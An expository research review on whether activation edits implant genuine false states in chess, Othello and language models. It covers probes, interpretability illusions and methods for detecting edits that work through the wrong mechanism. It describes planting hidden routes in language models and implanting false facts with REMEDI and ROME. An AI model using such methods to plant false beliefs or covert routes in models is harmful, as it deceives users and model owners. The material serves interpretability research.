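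The two results are compatible, because editing every layer is a much stronger intervention than editing once. If a simple rule has already produced the right moves by layer 3, a single edit to the board may not change them, but repeating the edit at every later layer might. The average of 0.112 also covers all the tested positions after move 30, including those in which the board appeared before the right moves. To separate the explanations, researchers could select only positions in which the right moves appear first, start editing after that point, and compare one edit with several. If a single edit changed the moves, later layers would normally be checking the early answer against the board. If only repeated edits changed them, the implanted disc could override the network's prediction in positions where the real disc had played little part in producing it.

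## Do chess edits reach the whole board, and does an implanted state last?

Flipping one Othello disc changes only about two legal moves on average. In chess, a researcher can remove the piece that a network was about to move, which makes most of its likely moves illegal. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, did this with networks trained on human games. Edits to an Othello network trained on human games had worked poorly, and Karvonen suspected that its dataset was too small. The chess networks learned from 16 million Lichess games, about 120 times as many.

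### Removing the piece that was about to move

Karvonen's two networks, one with 8 layers and the other with 16, learned to predict the next character in games written in standard chess notation. About 99.6 per cent of the smaller network's moves were legal, and 99.8 per cent of the larger one's. Linear probes then sorted each square into one of 13 states: empty, or holding one of six kinds of piece belonging to either player. The best probes got 99.1 per cent of squares right in the smaller network and 99.6 per cent in the larger, compared with about 75 per cent in untrained networks.

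For each test, Karvonen let the network pick a move and noted which piece it would move. In one example it was about to advance White's pawn from c2 to c3. Karvonen subtracted the probe's vector for "my pawn on c2" from the residual stream at several layers, while the move list in the input still left the pawn on c2. Karvonen then sampled five next moves from the edited network and checked whether they would be legal with the pawn gone. Over 5,000 positions, this gave 25,000 moves per network:

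| Network | Legal with the piece gone | Legal on the real board |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no edit | 40.5% | 99.9% |
| 16 layers, edited | 92.0% | 85.4% |
| 8 layers, no edit | 41.0% | 99.8% |
| 8 layers, edited | 90.4% | 81.8% |

The unedited networks did badly on the altered board mainly because they kept moving the missing piece.

### Does the edit only stop the piece from moving?

The rise from 40.5 to 92.0 per cent could occur even if the network doesn't treat c2 as empty. The edit might only stop it from moving the pawn, leaving it to choose among its other candidate moves as before. Such an edit might score even higher than 92 per cent, because removing a piece that was free to move rarely makes another piece's move illegal.

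The results for the real board count against this explanation. If the edited network were choosing among its old candidates, nearly all its moves would still be legal on the real board, but the rate fell from 99.9 to 85.4 per cent. Let *b* be the percentage of moves that are legal only on the altered board, and *c* the percentage that are legal only on the real one. Moves that are legal on both boards count equally towards both rates, so

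$$b - c = 92.0 - 85.4 = 6.6$$

Since *c* cannot be negative, at least 6.6 per cent of the sampled moves, or about 1,650, were legal only with the piece gone. For the 8-layer network the minimum is 8.6 per cent. Karvonen's example is a queen move from d3 to c2, a square that White's own pawn occupies on the real board. Such a move could also take a bishop, rook or queen through the vacated square.

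General damage is not a good explanation either. In the larger network, 14.6 per cent of moves after the edit were illegal on the real board, and at least 45 per cent of those were legal on the altered one. Removing one piece makes only a few new moves legal, so random errors would rarely produce them.

Karvonen also edited the 8-layer network one layer at a time. The success rate rose from 7.7 per cent at the first layer to 85.5 per cent at the fifth, then fell to 42.5 per cent at the last, barely above the rate with no edit. As in Othello, the edit seems to affect the output scores through later layers rather than directly.

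These results show that the edit does more than stop the piece from moving, but not that it affects the network's predictions across the whole board. Two local rules would be enough to explain the results: a pawn that is not on c2 cannot move from there, and a piece can move to or through c2 if nothing blocks it.

A harder test would use a piece that shields its king. Suppose White has a king on g1 and a pawn on f2, Black has a bishop on c5, and the squares between the bishop and the pawn are empty. If the pawn disappears, the king is in check, and White may only play moves that end the check. Even a pawn move on the far side of the board, from a2 to a3, becomes illegal, though the two local rules would still allow it.

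Karvonen's way of choosing pieces leaves out nearly all such cases. The pawn on f2 cannot legally move while it shields the king, so the network would rarely pick it to move, and the experiment would rarely remove it. Researchers could instead choose shielding pieces. If an edit made ordinary moves by other pieces unlikely and moves that end the check likely, its effect would have spread well beyond the edited square.

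### Half a million edits

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, ran 498,058 edits on a 12-layer chess network trained on Lichess games. The network has one token per square, so a normal move takes two tokens, the starting square and the destination. They found the square the network gave the highest probability, subtracted the probe's vector for the piece there, and added up the probability of all tokens that could form part of a legal move.

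Without an edit, this total was 0.997 on the real board and 0.410 on the board without the piece. The edit raised the second figure to 0.888. A random vector of the same length left the network's top choice unchanged in 98.75 per cent of cases, compared with 0.05 per cent for the probe's vector, so the effect of an edit depends on its direction as well as its size.

These figures are weaker evidence than Karvonen's against the sceptic's explanation. When the next token is a starting square, the network only has to output a square from which some piece can legally move. An edit that only stopped it from outputting the removed piece's square would score well. The measure also does not cover whether the token after the starting square would complete a legal move.

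One example in the same paper is stronger evidence against the sceptic's view. After White moved a pawn from e2 to e4 and Black replied d7 to d5, the network gave a probability of 75.8 per cent to capturing the d5 pawn with the e4 pawn. The researchers then edited the positions of two black pawns, putting one back on d7 and advancing the other from e7 to e5. This left White's e4 pawn with no legal move, because it was blocked and had nothing to capture. The network now gave moves by that pawn almost no probability and gave 76 per cent to moving the d2 pawn. The edit changed only Black's pawns, so it did not work by removing the piece whose moves became improbable. However, the changes on d5 and e5 were both next to White's pawn, so local rules could still explain the result.

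The implanted position is also one of the most common in chess, reached when Black replies e7 to e5. White usually moves the knight from g1 to f3 next, not the pawn on d2. So the edited network followed the rules of the implanted board, but it may not have made the predictions it would make if that board had arisen in play. Researchers could check by giving the unedited network the moves that lead to the position and comparing the two sets of probabilities. For any implanted board that real play can reach, this would be a stricter test than checking whether the predicted moves are legal.

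### Where chess edits fail

Davis and colleagues also built edits from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. Probes based on these features classified up to 88 per cent of squares correctly, compared with 95 per cent for ordinary linear probes. But edits based on the same features left the probability of legal moves at about 41 per cent, barely above the level without an edit. The features were good enough to classify most squares, but they did not provide directions that the network uses.

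In another comparison, the researchers added the activation from six tokens later in the same game to the current one. The total probability of legal tokens was then 0.550 on the current board and 0.620 on the later one. Because the researchers added the later activation instead of replacing the current one with it, the result mixed two boards. Six tokens normally amount to three single moves, so the two activations also came from different players' turns. This failure therefore does not show that a network cannot take over a state from another position.

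Even edits along good directions depend on their strength. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, removed pieces in 500 games and varied the length of the edit relative to the rescaled activation. With a suitable strength, about 92 per cent of the probability went to legal tokens on the altered board. For move number *x*, the middle of the effective range was roughly

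$$H(x) = 0.3 + 0.7e^{-x}$$

or about 0.39 at the second move and 0.30 by the fifth. The range also became narrower as the game went on. Davis and Sukthankar suggest that later activations contain finer detail, which a strong edit overwrites. The 2026 experiments used a strength of 0.5 throughout, which may partly explain their lower score.

Karvonen also saw a side effect. After the edit that removed the pawn on c2, the probe no longer detected a pawn there, but its readings for the other pawns had become less distinct. Such an edit is imperfect by Harding's control condition, and this damage could explain some of the 8 per cent of moves that were illegal even with the piece gone. When Karvonen searched for the best edit strength for each move separately, about 98 per cent of moves were legal. This is an upper bound, because the search selected for legal moves.

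### What remains after one move

All these experiments score only the next move or part of it. Karvonen's five moves per position are alternatives for the same turn, not a sequence. After a move, a transformer processes a longer list of moves, and the earlier part of that list still describes the real game.

How much of an edit can remain depends on how the researchers run the network. At each layer, every position in the list produces a key, which helps determine how much attention later positions pay to it, and a value, the information they take from it. To save work, a transformer normally caches these keys and values and computes new ones only for the newest token. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an edit to the last position lasts only if it affects keys or values that later steps use. If the researchers discard the cache and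 process the whole list again without the edit, only the edit's effect on the chosen move remains.

In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) measured how quickly an edit can fade. They trained a transformer to predict what an observer sees as two discs move in straight lines across a flat world. Another small network, which they call an inverse map, converts the discs' positions and velocities into an activation. They used it to replace the activation at the latest frame with one for a world where one of the discs was somewhere else.

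Each prediction received a score from −1, for a match with the real world, to +1, for a match with the implanted one. Across 32 test cases, the average score was +0.61 at the first prediction and −0.63 one step later. By then, the only remaining trace of the edit was one predicted frame with the disc in its new place. Every earlier frame showed the disc on its old path, and the second prediction mostly followed those earlier frames.

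Brodjian and colleagues made the edit last by rewriting those earlier frames. They calculated where the disc would have been if it had always been on its new path, used the network to generate matching frames, and replaced the old frames with these. In their examples, the new path then lasted through 15 more steps.

This solves the practical problem, but the implanted state now agrees with the input, so it is no longer false. The method would also be hard to apply to Othello. The game's rules are simple, but a disc's current colour does not reveal its earlier ones, and some altered boards could not have arisen from any legal sequence of moves.

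### A network with no record to consult

A recurrent network, by contrast, carries one hidden state from step to step and updates it with each new input, without keeping a separate record of earlier inputs. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026) used such a network to test whether a single edit could change a whole sequence of predictions.

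Liu and Chen's network predicts the motion of two discs that can collide in a closed arena, and its hidden state has 192 numbers. They compared hidden states from pairs of runs that were identical until one disc's velocity changed in one direction. They used the differences to find four directions in the hidden state, then fitted a linear formula that turns a requested change of velocity into how far to move the hidden state along each one. They applied the edit once, gave the network no further observations, and compared its next 12 steps with a simulator's.

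Two of three newly trained networks met the preset criteria both with and without collisions. The third met them with collisions, but without collisions only 71 per cent of its runs passed. Random edits of equal length did not produce the intended motion, nor did edits aimed at the wrong disc or made at the wrong time.

Edits to a disc's position, rather than its velocity, failed this comparison. The predictions passed the basic accuracy check, but so did predictions after a random edit or no edit, so passing it was not evidence that the intended edit had any effect. The same problem can arise in Othello when changing one disc affects few moves.

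After one step, only about 2 to 3 per cent of the successful edits' strength remained in the four directions where they began, and the rest had spread through the hidden state. Searching for the original vector at later steps would therefore have missed most of the effect, even though the predicted motion was still right.

This is good evidence that a network can carry an implanted state forward and develop its consequences, but it does not show that an implanted Othello disc would last. Once the observations stopped, nothing contradicted the edit in Liu and Chen's networks, whereas Othello-GPT always has the real move list. Their networks had also trained on sequences with sudden velocity changes like the implanted ones.

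### A test over several moves

The running Othello example shows what a longer test would need. After f5, f6, e6, f4, a researcher edits d5 from black to white and then adds Black's move g5. That move is legal on both boards and captures only f5, so the boards still differ only at d5. White's legal replies are:

| White's reply | Real board | Board with d5 white |
|---|---|---|
| c6 | legal | illegal |
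| f7, h5 | illegal | legal |
| d6, e7, g6, h4, h6 | legal | legal |

If the implanted disc lasts, the scores for f7 and h5 should rise and the score for c6 should fall without a second edit. The reply h5 is especially useful because it captures the three discs between h5 and the white disc on d5, four columns away. The added move must be legal on both the real and the implanted board. If Black instead played c5, which is legal only on the implanted board, the move list would no longer describe a real game, so there would be no real board for comparison.

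To preserve the implanted disc, the network has to change the reading on d5 from "yours" to "mine" when the turn changes, because "yours" means a white disc on Black's turn but a black one on White's. Keeping the edited vector unchanged would therefore not produce these scores.

The researcher also has to decide which stored states to edit, because changing only the position where a player placed the disc may not be enough. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) found that a language model's cache holds conclusions it has already drawn, concentrated on tokens such as delimiters. According to *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026), those later states can keep a conclusion after someone edits the states of the text it came from. Brodjian and colleagues similarly found, in a version of Othello without flipping, that editing a disc's colour only at the position where a player had placed it did not work,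 but that this edit helped when they also edited the latest position.

A useful experiment would therefore compare an edit to the latest position with an edit to the cached states for the whole game. Both would leave the move list unchanged, so the implanted disc would conflict with the input, which would not happen if the history were rewritten. If the first edit changed White's replies as predicted, the network would be carrying the false disc forward despite the real game in its cache. If only the second edit changed them, the network would be rebuilding the board on each turn from states spread over many positions.

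## Does the edit use the model's own processing or create an artefact?

By Harding's definition, an edited state is incorrect only if the later layers process it as usual. The legal-move scores do not show this directly. An edit to d5 could produce the same scores, raising c4 and c5 and lowering d3 and f3, through connections that no ordinary game activates. Similarly, someone who pushes a thermostat's strip hard enough to jolt a loose wire may start the furnace, but the strip's shape would not be the cause. If the edit worked this way, the outputs would be evidence about the edit, not about what the state for d5 represents in ordinary play.

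### A direction with two unrelated parts

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen when researchers edit an activation along a single direction. The edit measures how far the activation from a source input lies along a unit vector *v*, then moves the target's activation to the same point along *v*:

$$h' = h_{\text{target}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{target}})\,v$$

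Their toy network has three hidden numbers, *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₃, and outputs 2*h*₂ + *h*₃. Suppose a positive output means "d5 is black" and a negative one means "d5 is white". The hidden numbers are (1, 0, 1) when the disc is black and (−1, 0, −1) when it is white, so *h*₃ carries the disc's colour to the output. *h*₁ also follows the colour, but it has no effect on the output. Changing *h*₂ would change the output, but *h*₂ is always zero.

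In the plane of *h*₁ and *h*₂, the black game lies at (1, 0) and the white game at (−1, 0). Let *v* be the diagonal (1/√2, 1/√2). The black game lies 1/√2 along it and the white game −1/√2, so copying the white game's value into the black game gives

$$(1, 0) - \sqrt{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}, \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = (0, -1)$$

The output is now 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1, exactly as in a real white game, although *h*₃ still has its value for black:

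| Edit to the black game | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Along *h*₁ | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Along *h*₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Along the diagonal | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Along *h*₃ | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Editing *h*₁ or *h*₂ alone does not change the output. The diagonal edit does, because *h*₁ differs between the two games and moving along the diagonal turns that difference into a change in *h*₂. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

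Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in the language model GPT-2 Small. The model completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom met, and Tom handed the keys to" with the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which name came first, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute little. They looked for a direction that carries the signal, both in this MLP's hidden activations and in the residual stream. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until edits along it produce the desired outputs. The table shows how far each edit reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100 per cent means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

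| What the edit changes | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that doesn't affect anything downstream. The MLP has 3,072 hidden numbers but outputs only 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden layer have no effect on the output. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

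### What Wu and colleagues dispute

The developers of DAS rejected the word "illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, applied the test of removing the ignored part to the toy network's *good* direction, *h*₃. The output also ignores any change in which *h*₂ and *h*₃ cancel out, and *h*₃ lies partly along such a change. Splitting the direction gives

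$$(0, 0, 1) = (0, -0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)$$

where the output ignores the first vector on the right. With the values used above, editing along the whole direction moves the output from 1 to −1, but editing along the second vector alone moves it only to 0.6, a fifth of the way. The test would therefore reject the direction that really carries the signal.

They also questioned the experiments, because the MLP edit made GPT-2 choose the wrong name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regarded as a failure to find anything. A measure based on the gap between two scores can show a large effect without any change in behaviour. For example, an edit that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half the gap, but the model still chooses the right name. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that several components often contribute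 to one signal, and that three with an effect this size would be enough to change the answer.

Makelov and colleagues made a larger model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues also point out that such a direction may only return the source's answer, and would probably not work for other facts.

The two sides still disagree about which parts of a network count as its real units. Makelov and colleagues concede that, if the toy network's hidden numbers are redescribed along rotated axes, the diagonal becomes the direction that carries the signal and *h*₃ no longer looks special. They argue that attention heads and MLPs do different work in real models, so a description that mixes them explains less. They also find it implausible that every MLP between two communicating components contains a pair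 of signals that happen to cancel. Their best evidence is the result with random weights, because if a direction works whatever the MLP has learned, its success is not evidence of what the MLP has learned. But the reply shows that removing the ignored part is not a reliable test by itself.

### Leaving the range of ordinary activations

The good edit in the toy network also creates an off-distribution activation, one that the network would not produce on any ordinary input. The edit gives (1, 0, −1), whereas *h*₁ and *h*₃ are always equal in ordinary games. The mismatch does no harm here because the output ignores *h*₁.

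Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, explain why edits so often have this result. Suppose the activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius *r* in two dimensions. Measured from the centre, the source lies at (*u*₁, *u*₂) and the target at (*v*₁, *v*₂). Taking the first coordinate from the source and the second from the target gives (*u*₁, *v*₂), which lies outside the disc whenever

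$$u_1^2 + v_2^2 > r^2$$

Let *r* be 10, with the source at (8, 6) and the target at (−6, 8), both on the edge. The mixture is (8, 8), which is about 11.3 from the centre and so outside the disc. In the worst case, a source at (10, 0) and a target at (0, 10) give a point at distance 10√2, about 14.1. Some swaps stay well inside the disc, such as a source at (6, 8) and a target at (−8, 6), which give (6, 6). But with enough pairs, some swaps will leave it. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes avoids this problem, because any value of one coordinate can occur with any value of the others.

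Grant and colleagues then measured three common methods in language models: adding the average difference between two classes, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and DAS. Each method produced activations that differed from ordinary ones more than sets of ordinary activations differed from each other. They stress that this does not make the methods invalid. Many claims are unaffected if later computation ignores the shift, or if later layers respond only to whether a number is positive and the edit doesn't change its sign.

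They construct a harmful case with a hidden layer of four units. Activations of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and those of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). One unit in the next layer is active only when *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄ is above zero, so none of these four activations turns it on. The mean of class A minus the mean of class B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the expression to 0.5 and turns the unit on. The network now answers "A", but only because of a unit that is inactive for every real A. In an extended version of the example, the same edit gives "A" in some contexts and an unrelated third answer in others, so an edit that looks safe on the tested inputs may fail elsewhere.

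Grant and colleagues reduced the problem in DAS by adding a penalty that pulls edited activations towards ordinary ones with the intended values. Small penalties brought the activations closer without making the edits less accurate. But they warn that a hidden route could still be active even when the shift is smaller.

### Detecting hidden routes that researchers planted

In a real network, nobody knows in advance which successful edits rely on such routes. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted hidden routes in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The added units become active only above a threshold that no unedited test sentence reaches, so they did not change the models' answers to those sentences. Liu and Chen then ran about 1.4 million edits in 928 configurations, changing activations to turn a singular verb into a plural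 one, for example, or "he" into "she". They repeated each edit with the planted routes switched off. If the answer changed back, the edit had worked through a planted route rather than the model's own processing.

They scored detectors by the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a genuine one. A score of 0.5 is chance. The ranges below cover all models and both tasks:

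| Detector | Route drives single neurons outside their usual range | Every neuron stays in its usual range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from ordinary activations at the edited point | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Adding the unusual part of the edit to ordinary runs (Grant and colleagues) | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Holding later neurons to their usual ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| The same, after moving later activations towards ordinary ones | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

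Distance from ordinary activations, measured at the edited point, was often worse than chance at telling genuine successes from edits that worked through the wrong mechanism, because many of the wrong-mechanism edits stayed closer to ordinary activations than the genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push can change the answer through a hidden route, whereas the genuine route may need a larger push.

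Their own detector examines the later layers instead. It records each neuron's range in ordinary runs that give the same answer, repeats the edit while holding the neurons within those ranges, and measures how much of the model's preference for the answer disappears. This works well when the hidden route drives single neurons to unusual values, but is much less reliable when only the combination of values is unusual. In the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B, no detector reliably beat chance on such combination-only routes in the pronoun task.

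DAS tended to find the planted routes. When the researchers trained it on pronouns in models with the more visible kinds of route, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes depended mainly on the planted routes. Directions that DAS had learned in the unmodified model could also activate a planted route when the researchers applied them at up to four times the usual strength. In the two mid-sized models, 39 to 63 per cent of these directions' successes on pronouns came from activating a planted route. In GPT-2, penalising unusual activations in later layers during training cut the share of DAS successes that depended on planted routes from nearly all to under 5 per cent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 to 87–89 per cent.

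Without planted routes, at most 0.8 per cent of standard edits' successes in any model and task seemed to depend on unusual neuron activity. The main exception was a version of DAS in Qwen2.5-7B that had to avoid the most obvious directions, for which around 30 per cent of successes on verbs seemed to depend on such activity. These results suggest that standard edits rarely work by pushing single neurons beyond their usual range, but they are little evidence about unusual combinations of neuron activity. The same check detected 80 to 94 per cent of wrong-mechanism successes when the planted routes were visible in single neurons, but at most 2.6 per cent when they were not.

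### Maps that can fit any algorithm

An edit can also mislead because the method for finding the state is too flexible. Some researchers say a network implements an algorithm if they can match its activations to the algorithm's variables, and editing the activations has effects that match those of editing the variables. To edit the network, they use a reversible function to convert its activations into new coordinates, swap the coordinates assigned to one variable, and convert the result back with the inverse function.

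Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if this function can be arbitrarily complex, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. For example, different inputs must give different activations, and some activation must be able to produce each output. Roughly, the function can then compute the algorithm's variables from the input itself and pick an activation that leads to the required output, so the function performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. In an experiment on the two-name task, such functions predicted the effects of every edit in language models with random, untrained weights. They also fitted the algorithm to trained models too small to do the task.

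This is an old problem in the philosophy of computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, recall early theories on which a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping links the states of the two. Critics argued that this condition is too easy to satisfy unless the mapping is limited. Geiger and colleagues add that loose limits also allow too many claims about representation, since what a state represents depends partly on the algorithm it belongs to. One possible limit is to use only values that the network reaches on real inputs. That does not exclude the diagonal edit in the toy network, because the real white game lies at −1/√2 along the diagonal and the unusual value appears only in *h*₂.

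The theorem does not make Li and colleagues' 2022 Othello edits trivial, even though they used a nonlinear probe. The probe was trained only to predict the board from activations, without feedback on whether edits produced the right legal moves, whereas the functions in the theorem can take any form that makes the outputs match. Its high error rate on an untrained network also shows that it was not flexible enough to compute the board from arbitrary activations. Still, a nonlinear probe's output may change in response to small, unusual shifts in an activation that the later layers do not use. The success of the linear edits in 2023 is stronger evidence, because a fixed vector leaves much less room for the method itself to compute the answer.

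### How exposed are board edits?

Board edits avoid some of these problems because they change the residual stream. In Othello-GPT, each MLP has 2,048 neurons that feed into 512 numbers, so at least 1,536 dimensions of its hidden activations have no effect downstream. Searching those activations for useful directions would run the same risk as in GPT-2. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream safer because every update to a position passes through it. They also found no direction in GPT-2's residual stream without any effect on later components.

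Finding the directions with a linear probe also helps avoid artefacts. A probe trained on ordinary games learns nothing from an activation that is always zero. Its weight on that activation stays at its starting value, or shrinks if training penalises large weights. Training therefore does not push the probe to include a dormant part that happens to favour c4 and c5. DAS training can, because it rewards whatever produces the desired output.

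The strength of an edit remains a concern. Chess edits worked best within a limited range of strengths, and Liu and Chen's results show that overly strong edits can activate routes that weaker ones do not. Repeating an edit makes its total size harder to judge. Because additions to the residual stream can accumulate, adding the same vector at eight layers could shift the activation by up to eight times as much as adding it once.

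An appendix to *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* defends repeating the edit across layers. At any one layer, the activations at all positions together form a complete cut through the network, because everything the later layers compute depends on them. Li and colleagues edited only the last position, so later layers could recover the true board from the other positions. On this account, repeating the edit intervenes on several cuts, each containing a version of the board. The appendix adds that single-layer edits had some effect, and that a future method might succeed by editing all positions at one layer.

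This is a good reason to repeat the edit, but it does not show that the network would normally process the resulting activations. After the repeated edits, the last position carries a white disc on d5 at every edited layer, while the earlier positions still carry the history of a black one. Copying a complete cut from a different real game of the same length would avoid this conflict, but the test would be uninformative because the later layers would have to produce that game's predictions whatever the activations represented. An informative edit has to change one part of the state and leave the rest, so it always risks creating a combination that no game produces.

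On unreachable boards the problem is unavoidable, since no game produces the whole state. But Li and colleagues' edits produced very few errors there, which is hard to attribute to a hidden route. Liu and Chen's models chose between two answers, so even an arbitrary push would often favour the desired one, whereas Othello-GPT has to rank all the legal moves on the altered board above the illegal ones. A route that no game activates has had no training, so it would be unlikely to get the moves right for thousands of different boards. More plausibly, the later layers work much as they do in ordinary games.

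### Checks for a sound edit

For an edit that turns d5 white, these results suggest the following checks:

- Choose the type of probe or map in advance, and try the same method on an untrained network. If it works there too, its success says nothing about what training produced.
- Find the direction without using the outputs that will later count as success. If the method does optimise for outputs, test it on different squares and games.
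- Compare the size of the edit with real boards. Along the probe's direction, the edited activation should lie within the range found in games with a white disc on d5, including after any repeated edits.
- Apply random vectors of the same length, and vectors for other squares. Neither should produce the predicted changes to c4, c5, d3 and f3.
- Start with a single layer and add layers only as needed, reporting the result each time. An effect that appears only when the edit greatly exceeds its natural size is suspect.
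- Record the ranges of later neurons in real games where a white disc on d5 makes c4 or c5 legal, then repeat the edit with the neurons held to those ranges. The two moves should stay probable. Because unusual combinations can escape this check, repeat it after moving the later activations towards ordinary ones.
- Test the edit early and late in the game and with different surrounding discs, since a hidden route may do nothing in one position and change the prediction in another.

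## How a false fact is implanted in a language model

The rules of Othello and chess determine which outputs are consistent with a false board. Ordinary text has no such rules, but a short story about a few objects can limit the consistent outputs almost as clearly. A year before the first Othello edits, *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) used stories about beakers of coloured liquid.

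### Emptying a beaker that the text leaves full

Each text first describes the contents of the beakers, such as "the first beaker has 2 green", and then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix. The language models BART and T5 learned to produce the next instruction. Both have an encoder, which turns the text so far into one vector per token, and a decoder, which generates a continuation from those vectors. The encoder uses later words as well as earlier ones, so the vectors for a beaker's opening description can reflect what happens to it afterwards. Linear probes on those vectors recovered the final contents of about 75 per cent of beakers, compared with 63 per cent for a baseline that assumed nothing had changed.

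The researchers wrote pairs of texts that began the same way, then described draining the first beaker in one text and the second beaker in the other. They encoded both texts and kept the vectors from the first, except that they replaced those for the description of the second beaker with the vectors from the second text. The words at those positions are identical in the two texts, so only the activations differ. If the vectors carry each beaker's current state, the combined vectors should represent both beakers as empty, which neither text describes and which is false for the first text.

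An instruction suits two empty beakers if it doesn't drain, pour or mix either of them. The mixture made such instructions much more common:

| Vectors given to the decoder | BART | T5 |
|---|---|---|
| First text (first beaker drained) | 20.4% | 37.9% |
| Second text (second beaker drained) | 16.1% | 29.1% |
| Mixture | 57.7% | 75.4% |

With unmixed vectors, 87 to 96 per cent of instructions fit the situation the text described, so the edit works less reliably than ordinary processing. The test also shares a weakness with the chess experiments that removed a piece, because an edit that merely stopped the model from mentioning the second beaker would pass. If researchers changed the amount from two units to three and the model then drained three, the result would be harder to explain away. Li, Nye and Andreas also leave open whether the models' own mistakes come from mistaken internal states,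 and a sceptic about edited errors would most want evidence on this.

### Editing a stored fact through activations

The contents of a beaker come from the text, whereas a model learns in training that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, changed such facts without touching the weights. Their method, REMEDI, replaces the activation at the last token of a name with

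$$z = h_{\text{entity}} + W h_{\text{attr}} + b$$

Here *h* with subscript "entity" is the original activation, and *h* with subscript "attr" is the model's average activation as it processes a statement of the new fact, such as "plays the oboe". The matrix *W* and the vector *b* turn that average into an edit. The researchers fitted *W* and *b* on 5,000 examples. Training rewarded edits that made a suitable continuation more probable and the old answer less probable, and penalised changes to the words in between.

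They then tested the same *W* and *b* on 5,000 other facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The edits made the false answer more probable than the true one in 98.2 per cent of cases, compared with 80.2 per cent when the false fact was stated in the prompt. Because REMEDI selects its edits by their effect on outputs, its results may be artefacts of the kind described in the previous section. But a single map that works for thousands of unseen facts is harder to dismiss as an artefact than a direction fitted to one answer.

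Two further results connect the edits to the model's ordinary processing. In the first, the researchers used the map as a probe, checking whether the unedited activation for a name was closer to the edit for the true attribute or to the edit for a false one. The result correlated at 0.26 with the model's mistakes, compared with 0.09 in an untrained network. The correlation is weak, but it suggests the editing directions overlap with ones the model already uses. In the second, GPT-J was given a sentence from a person's biography and named their occupation correctly 55 per cent of the time. An edit built from the same sentence raised this to 71 per cent. This resembles what Harding calls a correct intervention, in which setting a state to the true value repairs the output, although the experiment did not check which other properties the edit disturbed.

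Such edits can change more than the intended fact. When Hernandez and colleagues gave the mathematician Leonhard Euler the attribute "domain of activity is opera", GPT-J described a composer who was born in Venice and had studied in Rome. The researchers point out that this reflects a real correlation, because opera has closer ties to Italy than to Switzerland. But Euler would still have been Swiss if he had composed operas, so the new details reflect what usually goes with opera rather than what would follow from that one change.

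### ROME, step by step

The best-known method for implanting false facts is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). ROME first finds an activation that makes the model give the false answer, then changes the weights so that the subject's name produces that activation.

The researchers first look for where the model recalls a fact, using a method they call causal tracing. They run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal, and they save all its activations. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which usually stops the model from answering "Seattle". In the third, they add the same noise but restore one saved activation. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that activation matters to the answer.

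The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Restoring a single activation, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15, brought back 8.7 points. Restoring only an MLP's contribution at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve properties of the subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies them to the position where the model produces the answer.

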